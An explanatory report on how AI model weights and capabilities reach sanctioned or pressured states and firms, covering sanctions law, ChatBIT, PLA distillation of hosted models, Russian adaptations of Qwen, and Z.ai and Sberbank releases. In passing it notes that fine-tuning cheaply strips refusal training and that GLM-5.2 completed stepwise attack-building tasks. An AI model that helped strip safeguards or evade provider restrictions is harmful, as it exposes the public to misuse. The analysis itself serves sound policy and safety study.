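# How AI model weights and capabilities leak through sanctioned or financially pressured states and organisations

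## Model weights, sanctions and financial pressure

A trained AI model is a file of numbers. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it, and making another copy costs almost nothing. Governments use sanctions and export controls to keep money, goods and technology from particular states, companies and people. Debt or falling revenue can put an organisation under just as much pressure. What happens to the AI models a state or company holds when it loses access to markets or runs short of money, and how does it get the models it wants?

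How model weights and capabilities leak depends partly on technology, since the usual ways of sharing a model give recipients very different things. It also depends on law. People use "sanctioned" for companies subject to any of several American measures, some of which forbid much less than the word suggests.

### Weights and the ways of sharing them

A model's weights are the numbers stored in its file. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model turns an input such as a question into a useful output such as an answer, and they hold what the model has learned. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the file avoids nearly all of that cost and pays only for the machines to run the model.

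Most users have hosted access to a model and never receive its weights. The model runs on the provider's servers, and users send it requests through an app or through an API, an interface that lets other software connect to it. Some providers will even customise a model for a customer while keeping the weights. The provider, and any government with power over it, can therefore refuse a request, close an account or cut off a country. In June 2026, foreign users of Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, lost access for nearly three weeks because of a letter from the US Commerce Department, according to an article in the National Law Review.

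An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they do with it. This lets a hospital keep its records in-house, but it also makes misuse harder to detect. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object to the common practice of calling such models "open source", because developers usually withhold the training data and much of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Withholding these hardly limits the spread of capabilities, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model.

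Fine-tuning is the usual way to change a model. The user trains the model further on a smaller set of data to produce a variant with different skills or behaviour. Developers do this to make a model better at tasks such as legal drafting or at a language with few speakers. The same procedure can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and Özcan and her co-authors describe the cost and effort as minimal. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

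In distillation, someone sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers and trains a second model to give similar ones. This requires only hosted access to the first model, not its weights. The second model gains some of the first one's skill, though how much is disputed.

Publication is the only one of these ways of sharing that cannot be reversed. GitHub and Hugging Face, the sites where most developers post their code and models, can delete a file. Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but a determined user will find a copy posted elsewhere or kept on a disk. The provider of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas a developer who has published weights can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. A government that blacklists a developer after a release can obstruct its next model but cannot recall the weights already published.

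Licence terms give a developer less control over model weights than keeping the weights private. A developer may publish weights on condition that nobody uses them for weapons, but to enforce that condition it must discover the breach and then find a court with jurisdiction over the user.

### What the legal measures forbid

The harshest American measure is the blocking sanction, which the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) imposes, usually by adding a name to its list of Specially Designated Nationals. Blocking freezes any property the target owns that is in the United States or held by an American person or company anywhere. The target keeps legal title but may not sell, move or use the property without permission, and Americans may not deal with the target. The freeze also covers any company in which blocked persons together own half or more, even if the company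 itself is not listed. Since OFAC counts intangible assets as property, a blocked developer's weights on an American cloud server would presumably be frozen too. The United States also bans most trade with the whole of Cuba, Iran, North Korea and three Russian-held regions of Ukraine.

US blocking sanctions apply primarily to Americans. Foreign companies do not have the same general duty to comply, but they must not cause an American to violate the sanctions or help anyone evade them.

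Many sanctions programmes also exempt "informational materials". *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025), a guide from the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports the Linux operating system, interprets this exemption as covering existing open source code. Under that interpretation, an American programmer may accept a correction that a blocked company's engineer sends unasked. Discussing it with the engineer, or asking for changes, could count as providing a service, which the sanctions prohibit. The guide is about source code, and it notes that OFAC had issued no clear guidance even on that. The exemption might well cover published weights too, but anyone who downloads a blocked developer's model on that basis is guessing that it does.

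The Commerce Department maintains a separate Entity List through its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS first published the list in February 1997 to flag organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to include activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), updated in November 2025, a seller needs a licence before sending a listed organisation the controlled goods, software or technology that its entry covers. The requirement applies to re-exports from third countries as well as direct shipments from the United States. BIS usually reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

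The list restricts little besides exports. BIS says an American company can still have dealings with a listed organisation, but advises caution. A listing does not prohibit purchases from the organisation or, in itself, bank transfers, and BIS has no jurisdiction over imports. Downloading weights that a listed company has published most resembles an import, since a file comes in and nothing controlled goes out. A listing therefore limits what others may send the company, especially advanced chips, but does not in itself stop anyone from downloading what the company publishes.

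A listing also covers only the named legal entity, so a separately incorporated subsidiary is not restricted unless it acts as a front for its parent. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule automatically extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. That November it announced a one-year suspension of the rule (BIS, 2025), and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

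A company removed from the Entity List may still be unable to buy some items, because the Commerce Department can also require an export licence based on what the item is, where it is going or how the buyer means to use it. In January 2026, for example, the department began to consider exports to China of AI chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case, on nine conditions, according to the National Law Review. One condition is that cloud companies receiving the chips must promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. A further rule, of 16 November 2026, adds controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data centre activities that involve remote access to computing power, as the law firm Wiley reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

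The Pentagon also keeps a list of "Chinese military companies" under Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021, and must update it every year until the end of 2030. Mondaq's *U.S. Department Of War Expands Section 1260H List* (2026) counts 188 entities in the June 2026 version. They include Alibaba, which publishes the open-weight Qwen models, and the search company Baidu. The grounds for listing a company can be thin. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) bases both companies' designations on affiliation with China's industry ministry and indirect affiliation with the commission that supervises state-owned assets. Alibaba denies any military ties and is suing to get off the list.

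The Section 1260H list mostly regulates the Pentagon's own purchasing. A designation does not by itself impose sanctions or prohibit commercial transactions, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. American businesses outside defence contracting can still use Alibaba's Qwen. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not buy directly from listed companies, and from 2027 it may not buy their products through third parties either. It must also refuse contracts to firms that share lobbyists with a listed company, although a judge suspended that rule for Alibaba's lobbyists on 26 October, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. Exports to a listed company remain lawful unless some other control applies, but Morrison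 Foerster advises exporters to check more carefully for military use.

All of these are American measures. The European Union, Britain, Japan and China, among others, have their own sanctions programmes, and a company may be free to trade under one programme but not another.

### What pressure does to the holder of a model

Pressure gives an organisation a reason to acquire what it cannot buy. For example, Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta, was allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited this, as Özcan and colleagues note. An organisation that is refused one model may also turn to a substitute, and substitutes are now good enough for many purposes, even if they lag by some months. The National Law Review cites American government evaluators who in May 2026 put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about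 eight months behind the leading models. In July they judged another, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model about six months older.

Pressure can also give an organisation a reason to sell or publish models it already has. If a developer goes bankrupt, its models may be among the few assets its creditors can sell. A developer that has lost its foreign customers might instead publish its weights to keep its work in use and its name known. That motive is hard to establish from a release alone, because developers under no restriction publish weights too. Alibaba's Qwen was already a leading open-weight family in August 2025, ten months before the Pentagon listed the company, so the listing cannot explain those earlier releases.

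The remaining effect is exposure to coercion and bribery. An engineer with heavy debts might accept money for a copy of the weights, or a company that depends on one government for its licences and funding might find it hard to refuse a request for its model. Both cases are hypothetical. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

Sanctions and financial pressure can also limit leaks, because a developer that cannot buy chips trains fewer and weaker models and so has less worth leaking. The definitions do not determine whether sanctions, on balance, spread capabilities or confine them.

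### What can move, and by which channels

Four things can pass to a new holder, and the model weights are the most complete of them. A copy performs exactly as the original does, and the owner may not notice the copying because the original stays in place.

A fine-tuned model has the original's general ability plus whatever the fine-tuning added. It can be more dangerous than the original in one narrow field, and whoever fine-tuned it, who may have no connection with the original developer, decides who gets it.

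When someone copies a capability through a model's outputs, they get a different model with some of the same skills. They receive only answers from the original developer's model, without any of its files.

Know-how is the knowledge of how to build a model, such as which data to use, which settings work and which expensive experiments failed. It is held in internal documents and people's memories, and a recipient still needs chips, data and time to use it. Export law covers some of this knowledge. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee of an organisation on the Entity List, BIS may treat this as an export and require a licence, even when both are in California. The rules do not cover fundamental research that the researchers are free to publish.

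| Channel | What passes | What the recipient still needs | Where the pressure lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a published model | Weights, which become a fine-tuned variant | Computing power and training data | On the recipient, who cannot buy a better model |
| Publication by a restricted developer | Weights | Computing power | On the developer, who has lost customers or suppliers |
| Distillation of a hosted model | A capability, through outputs | Accounts with the provider and a model to train | On the recipient, who lacks the chips or money to match the original |
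| Purchase through a third country | Hosted access or computing power | A go-between whom the measure does not reach | On the recipient, who cannot buy directly |
| An insider | Weights or know-how | Computing power and, for know-how, a team able to use it | On the insider, through debt or threats, or on the recipient |
| A bankruptcy sale | Weights, variants and perhaps staff | The purchase price | On the seller, who owes money |

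A purchase through a third country may not transfer any of the four at first. The buyer gets access to a model or chips, and can then distil the model or train its own.

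## Sanctioned users who adapt published models: ChatBIT and Russia

People who download a published model and train it further often write papers about it, so the public evidence for this channel is unusually good. The best-known case is ChatBIT, which Chinese researchers built on a model from Meta and described in a journal in 2024. Its base model dates from early 2023 and is long out of date, so ChatBIT is a poor guide to what China's military can do with AI today.

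### ChatBIT

In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) set out to build a model for analysts of open-source intelligence, meaning information from public sources. They thought existing models made up too much to be suitable. Two of the six authors worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The others were at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University.

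The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune Meta's LLaMA-13B, a model with 13 billion weights. Some accounts give the base model as Llama 2, including *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. But Zhang and colleagues name the first generation of Llama, and Cheung also cites the February 2023 paper in which Meta introduced it.

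The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned variant of the same Llama model, on questions about military knowledge. They scored the answers with BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. BLEU mainly measures how much of the model's answer appears in the reference, and ROUGE measures how much of the reference appears in the answer. ChatBIT led by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1 (single words), 2.26 on ROUGE-2 (pairs of words) and 1.59 on ROUGE-L (the longest shared word sequence, allowing gaps).

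These leads are modest, and the measures are bad at detecting made-up facts, which the researchers wanted to reduce. An answer that is worded as expected but names the wrong missile scores well, and a correct answer in unexpected words scores badly. Cheung describes two of the researchers' own examples, which are more informative. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, and Vicuna gave a wrong account. Asked how to measure a weapon's contribution to combat power, Vicuna gave an answer that was merely superficial. Both variants started from the same weights, so the comparison suggests that military data improves answers to military questions, but it doesn't show how good ChatBIT was by any wider standard.

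A much bigger claim circulated in the press. In the headline of *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model*, Tom's Hardware credited ChatBIT with about 90% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4. That figure was for Vicuna, and Cheung calls even Vicuna's figure alleged. ChatBIT's narrow lead over Vicuna in military vocabulary does not show that it matches Vicuna's general score.

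Meta's terms prohibited the project. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report by Pomfret and Pang from November 2024, quoted a clause against use for “military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage”. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. Meta could do little to enforce its terms because the weights were already public. A Meta spokesperson argued that a single, outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

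Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much. She called 100,000 records a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of tokens (pieces of text) that most models are trained on. Meta had an obvious interest in playing down the work, and the comparison is a little unfair, since fine-tuning always uses far less data than the original training. LLaMA-13B had already been trained on about a trillion tokens. Still, 100,000 records are better suited to teaching a model terms, facts and a style of answer than to making it much more capable.

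There is no public evidence that ChatBIT entered service. Its developers described strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore later, and Pomfret and Pang could not confirm its capabilities.

Other Chinese researchers studied Llama for uses closer to combat. A team at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program, trained by trial and error, made rapid adjustments. Cheung reports that this raised the score for jamming strategies in one simulation by roughly 25–31%. Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, a state arms maker, studied using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Police researchers looked at using Llama to summarise incidents and sort reports. A heading in Cheung's article describes models for policing and electronic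 warfare as “deployed”, but the text under it describes studies and a simulation.

American export rules require a licence to send many goods and technologies to the Chinese military, whether or not the buyer is on a list. AVIC and NORINCO also fall under a presidential order of June 2021 that bars Americans from buying their shares and bonds. Neither measure stopped Chinese engineers from downloading a file that anyone could download.

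### Why adaptation is cheap

Fine-tuning is cheap partly because some methods train very few numbers. The most popular is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Cheung calls a crucial strategy for customising Llama. The following example uses the dimensions of LLaMA-13B, but it is only an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues say they fine-tuned the model but it is not known whether they used LoRA.

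A language model consists mostly of matrices, tables of weights that transform the numbers passing through the model. Take one with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns. It has 5,120 × 5,120 entries, or about 26.2 million, and ordinary fine-tuning may alter every one. LoRA freezes this matrix, W, and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

B has 5,120 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 5,120 columns. Their product BA is the same size as W, so the correction can change every entry. But training only has to find the 2 × 5,120 × 16 = 163,840 entries of B and A, about 0.6% as many as W has. The correction's rank, 16, limits how complicated the change can be. The method works because teaching a model a new subject or style usually takes a fairly simple change.

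Each of LLaMA-13B's 40 layers has four matrices of this size in the part that relates the words of a text to one another, for a total of 160. Rank-16 corrections for all of them contain about 26.2 million numbers, or 0.2% as many as the model. At two bytes per number, the corrections take up about 52 megabytes, compared with 26 gigabytes for the model. Anyone who already has the base model needs only the smaller file to reproduce the variant.

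LoRA mainly saves memory. For each weight that training changes, the computer must store several other numbers, such as a record of recent adjustments, and LoRA avoids storing these for the frozen weights. Every training example must still pass through the entire model, so the amount of computation does not also fall to 0.6%. LoRA also does not make it easier to collect good examples or to check whether the finished variant's answers are accurate, and these may well be the harder jobs for a military user.

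### From downloaded weights to hosted models

Newer evidence from China mostly concerns hosted models rather than published ones. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Military Times, 2026), a Reuters story from July 2026, covers more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Cheung had analysed over 60 of them for Jamestown, and Reuters added about two dozen. The documents mainly concern distillation, and several of the models whose outputs the researchers collected were American models available to them only through hosted access.

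In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified material and meant the domestic model to run entirely inside military networks. According to Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, the team found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. This is a good result, but it covers only one narrow task and a comparison with a model that was already old. At the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that classifies social media posts.

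ChatBIT's makers did not need access to Meta's servers, but users of GPT-3.5 and Claude depend on the provider's. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer Claude commercially in China and monitors for breaches of its policy, but some use evidently got through. Once the researchers have trained their own model on the outputs, the provider has no more control over it than Meta had over ChatBIT.

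The figure of 80 is a weak measure of how much American technology the PLA has absorbed. It includes a 2024 paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology on shrinking an image-processing model to fit on drones, and one from the Academy of Military Science on recognising targets at sea. Military Times does not connect either paper with an American model. Three footnotes in Cheung's 2026 article are also out of order. The footnote for the claim about removing hidden watermarks from copied models, for example, cites a paper on classifying text with limited hardware. Reuters says it verified the literature, so the error probably does not undermine the main finding, but readers will have trouble checking particular claims.

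Cheung estimates that the papers appeared one to two years after the work they describe. The experiments therefore used the leading models of 2023 and 2024, and current practice is probably more advanced. Even so, Cheung considers distilled Western models important but not decisive in Chinese AI.

### Russia

Russian organisations need other people's weights more than Chinese ones do. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that Russia designs processors but cannot make them in quantity. Its two main designers relied on factories in Taiwan, which stopped shipping after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Chinese factories were reluctant to replace them because they feared American sanctions. Importers still bring in advanced chips through intermediaries, but at higher prices and less reliably. A company in this position can fine-tune an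 existing model on a small cluster of machines far more easily than it can train a large model.

The US Treasury placed the Russian bank T-Bank, formerly Tinkoff, under blocking sanctions in July 2023. In late 2024 the bank released T-lite and T-Pro, language models it made by further training Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on Russian web pages, books and code, along with its own data. T-Pro 2.0 is based on the newer Qwen 3. The bank says this approach costs up to 90% less than training from scratch. That is a self-reported maximum, but a large saving is plausible because Alibaba had already paid for the most expensive part of the training.

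American sanctions did little to prevent this. Alibaba is not an American company, and it had published the weights for anyone to use, so T-Bank needed no special agreement. The blocked bank then published its own variants on Hugging Face, an American site. Sberbank, which trains its own models, has also published weights.

The Russian search company Yandex runs a cloud platform where businesses can choose among several models. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), drawing on the Russian daily Kommersant, gives Yandex's figures for the share of tokens each model processed in the first half of 2026. Yandex's own models handled 54%, Qwen 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 7.5%. Use of Chinese models on the platform had grown more than fivefold from the year before. On a rival cloud owned by the telecoms company MTS, it was 11 times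 higher in those six months than in all of 2025.

The customers get hosted access, but from a Russian company, Yandex. Yandex presumably runs the published weights on its own machines, and if so, OpenAI cannot monitor the customers or cut them off.

The figures also do not depend on any measure that names Yandex or its customers. Sanctions have kept many Western companies from operating officially in Russia, which makes their services harder to pay for. But Meduza's sources also say that Chinese models are low-priced and improving, and that demand for them is growing outside Russia too. Sanctions explain some of the shift, but it is hard to say how much.

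These are mostly business uses. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, finds that Russia also adapts Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and the French Mistral models for government and military applications. Bondar drew on official documents, media reports, more than 150 Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Although the report is about drones, Bondar states this finding in general terms and does not tie any of the four model families to a particular drone.

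The study's strongest evidence of autonomy concerns the V2U, a Russian attack drone that appears to choose its own targets. Ukrainian analysts who examined captured V2Us found no equipment for controlling them by radio, but did find a computer powerful enough to recognise objects and make decisions. Such a drone needs software that interprets camera images quickly on a small computer, whereas large language models are built for tasks such as summarising reports or writing code. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) also describes Russian drones that steer by camera to resist jamming, but places Russia behind in large language models. Russia's progress with self-guiding drones is therefore weak evidence that published language models helped.

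The role of open weights in these weapons is uncertain, but imported electronics have a much clearer connection to them. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems, and more than half came from US-headquartered companies. American firms supplied 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, most of it ordinary commercial equipment. China accounted for less than 9% of all the components. The chips reached Russia despite sanctions.

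Reliance on foreign models also goes against official policy. In November 2025 Vladimir Putin insisted that defence, the security services and public administration use only AI developed in Russia. A Russian variant of Qwen might formally satisfy that rule. Russia's register of domestic software had a similar gap until recently, because it did not restrict open-source code of any origin.

### Iran and North Korea

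The evidence from Iran and North Korea is mostly about people using AI tools rather than adapting published models. Both countries are under American trade bans. The United Nations has also had sanctions on North Korea since 2006, and in August 2025 Britain, France and Germany began the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran.

Arnold (2026) writes in *Algorithms of Evasion*, a Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) paper, that both states are developing and deploying AI models to evade sanctions. The best-described case is North Korea's remote IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false names and earn money for the government. They use generative AI to write CVs and cover letters and to invent online identities. According to RUSI's *Beware the Robots*, some alter their faces during video interviews, a practice the FBI has also warned about.

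This is a real gain for a sanctioned state, but a small gain in AI capability. A convincing cover letter does not require a leading model, and North Korea was placing workers abroad long before these tools existed. Arnold thinks AI makes familiar methods of evasion faster and larger in scale without replacing them. The IT workers could do most of this through hosted services if they hid their identities and locations, as they already do from employers. With downloaded weights they would not need to hide these from a provider, but the examples don't show which they use. One of Arnold's Iranian cases, about a company that makes navigation modules for military drones, mainly concerns payments in the cryptocurrency Tether and involves no language model.

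### What the borrowed models added

Cheung concluded in 2024 that adapted Llama models were improving China's defence capabilities. The papers show that researchers tried to do this, and sometimes that a variant did better than another model on a test. To establish harm, one must also know whether anyone put the variant to practical use, and what the same people would have done without Llama's weights.

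Within the year, a Chinese defence institute could evidently do work similar to ChatBIT's without Meta's model. In *Large language models for open-source intelligence information extraction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model from the Chinese GLM family to pick out names, relationships and events from open-source material. Most of them worked at an institute of China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state missile maker. They reported good results. Nobody seems to have tested their model against ChatBIT, and pulling facts from documents is a little different from answering questions, so the two cannot be ranked.

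By 2025 the PLA had better domestic models to choose from. Recorded Future (2025), an American threat intelligence company, judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had used models from both foreign developers, including Meta and OpenAI, and Chinese ones, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, for intelligence tools. According to NZ Herald's article on this research, *The name is Bot, James Bot*, Chinese military and intelligence agencies appeared to turn quickly to DeepSeek after it released a strong model in December 2024. By the end of February 2025, military procurement records showed companies offering DeepSeek's technology.

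Reuters found the same preference later that year. The Decoder's *Reuters: Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China’s military research* summarises an analysis of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement documents, in which several PLA tenders named DeepSeek and only one named Qwen. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, and estimated that human planners would need 48 hours. The researchers were describing their own system, but their account does at least show that Chinese military researchers now look to DeepSeek for a base model.

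So Llama plausibly gave the PLA at most a head start, perhaps a year or so in which its researchers could experiment with a better base model than they would otherwise have had. Some of that experience would carry over, because a team that has learned to prepare military data for one model can reuse the data and the skill on the next. Such a head start is hard to measure, and comparing finished models would not reveal it.

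AVIC's jamming experiment has a similar gap. Adding a language model to the training of a jamming program produced a gain of 25–31%, but this doesn't show how much of the gain depended on that model being Llama 2. A Chinese model of similar ability might have done as well. The gain was also measured in simulation, which falls far short of showing that the jammer would work against a real radar.

Russia depends more heavily on outsiders. If Alibaba had not published Qwen, T-Bank could have tried Llama, Mistral or DeepSeek, perhaps with worse Russian or at a higher cost. If all of these had been unavailable, it would have faced something much nearer the full cost of a new model, in a country short of chips and data centres. Having many published models to choose from matters more to such a user than any one release. The same holds for the users who sent 7.5% of Yandex's traffic to gpt-oss,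 since Qwen and DeepSeek were available on the same platform. Without gpt-oss, they would have lost whatever made them prefer it for those tasks, which might be quality, price or habit.

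## Sanctioned developers who publish weights: Z.ai and Sberbank

T-Bank and the makers of ChatBIT built on models that other companies had published. Some companies that publish models are themselves under American restrictions. Z.ai, a Beijing developer on the Entity List, publishes some of the world's strongest open-weight models. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is under blocking sanctions, which are much harsher. It also publishes its models and offers to adapt them for foreign governments.

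### Z.ai and the Beijing Academy on the Entity List

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 under the name Zhipu AI. On 16 January 2025 the Commerce Department added it and nine related companies to the Entity List. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives a one-sentence reason: the companies advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It names no project or military customer. Anyone supplying the companies with items subject to American export rules needs a licence, and applications face the usual presumption of denial. The listing will be hard to undo, because the committee of officials that runs the list adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

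Zhipu objected that the decision had no factual basis. In a statement reproduced in Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, it said it had its own technology for every stage of building a large model and that the listing would not materially affect its business. A company in its position would probably say this whether or not it was true, but it has grown quickly since. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, after doubling every year since 2022. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by mid-July the market valued it at about $65 billion. It might have grown faster with unrestricted access to American chips.

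Z.ai also kept publishing. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Z.ai's GLM-4.6 shared first place among open-weight models in early December 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on rival answers. GLM-5.2 followed on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the licence text with it. The licence doesn't prohibit military use, whereas Meta's terms prohibited what the makers of ChatBIT did.

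CAISI's evaluators downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on Nvidia chips that Z.ai could not buy without a licence. They concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Some of their scores, in per cent, are below.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
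| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench (turning known browser flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matches the American models on science questions but falls well behind on programming and hacking. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which is private, so no developer can have trained on the answers. DIGIT reports that Graphistry found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.8 on one set of hacking puzzles, whereas CAISI found it nine points behind on its own set. The hacking scores also understate what GLM-5.2 offers an attacker, because CAISI switched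 off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests, and those safeguards are on for ordinary customers.

GLM-5.2 has weaker built-in safeguards than the American models. It refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI measured only what a user can get by asking the model, without first fine-tuning it to remove its refusals.

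The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory that also publishes models, was one of roughly 80 organisations from several countries added to the Entity List in March 2025. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* reports that the US listed the academy and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology on the grounds that they had developed large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes. The academy said it was shocked that a private non-profit research institution had been listed, called the decision baseless and asked Washington to withdraw it. Being a non-profit does not rule out military work, but the public reason for the listing gives as few details as the one for Z.ai.

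### Sberbank's models and its offer to other governments

The Russian state owns half of Sberbank plus one share. The US Treasury placed the bank under blocking sanctions in April 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, and Britain and the European Union froze its assets the same year. An American company may buy from Z.ai but may not do business with Sberbank at all.

In November 2025 Sberbank published the weights of GigaChat Ultra Preview under the MIT licence. The model has 702 billion weights in a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only a small part of the network, here about 36 billion weights. Each answer therefore takes much less computation, although the machines must still hold the whole model in memory. The bank's own description, salute-developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, states that its engineers trained the model from scratch, without foreign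 weights.

In the same description, Sberbank names the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 as the inspiration for GigaChat's design, so it took know-how from an open release even though it took no weights. The training data also included about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which AI models produce or rework. The description doesn't identify the models that supplied most of this text, so it is unclear whether GigaChat learned partly from foreign ones.

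Sberbank reported that its GigaChat preview, which was still being trained, scored 72.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Meinhardt and colleagues list higher scores for two models that were already available: 80.8% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 83.5% for GLM-4.6. Test conditions vary, so a difference of two or three points would mean little, but these gaps are larger. There is little independent evaluation of GigaChat. Meinhardt and colleagues found no Russian model among the top 25 open-weight models on Chatbot Arena two weeks after the release, but this is weak evidence because GigaChat may not have been entered.

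Sberbank's newer flagship, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, is smaller, at 432 billion weights, and better. The bank reports an average of 60.1 over 15 tests, against 46.2 for its predecessor and 61.0 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2. Several of the tests are in Russian, which favours GigaChat. On Terminal-Bench 2, where a model works through tasks on a computer's command line, GigaChat scored 13.5% and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 29.2%. DeepSeek had by then released a better model, V4.

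Sberbank first presented its open models as useful to Russian companies. Andrey Belevtsev, its head of technology development, said any Russian company could run the models inside its own secure systems and fine-tune them on sensitive data, as quoted in IT Brief UK's *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media* (2025). By October 2026 the bank was describing open models as a tool for influencing the world market, according to Vedomosti's *Сбербанк назвал открытые ИИ-модели инструментом влияния на мировой рынок* (2026).

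Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chairman, told Reuters before the St Petersburg economic forum in June 2026 that the bank would build "sovereign" models for friendly states. Dnes.bg's *Руският изкуствен интелект изостава, но имал отлични "традиционни ценности* reports his remarks. He admitted that such a model would at first be slower, and in some areas less intelligent, than those of Anthropic or DeepSeek, but said that it would respect traditional values. He said interested governments could already download GigaChat but lacked specialists who could configure and train it to avoid content that the state considers undesirable.

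So Sberbank is giving away the weights and selling the labour of adapting them. Sanctions affect the two differently because a download involves no payment or contract, while a government that hires Sberbank must pay a blocked bank, and other banks with American business may refuse to handle the money. The government must also accept a supplier under close Russian state influence. Russia's new AI law puts domestic models under state control, and Moscow wants to sell the same arrangement abroad, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026).

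Vedyakhin spoke of governments that had approached the bank and were ready to pay, but the published account of the interview names none. A press release from Sber, as the bank also calls itself, describes a language-model partnership with the United Arab Emirates as promising but in need of serious technical and legal groundwork. The weights have a small audience so far. Hugging Face showed 1,308 downloads of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in a month, which is low for a flagship model, even though the figure leaves out copies that people pass on and the multiple users one download may serve.

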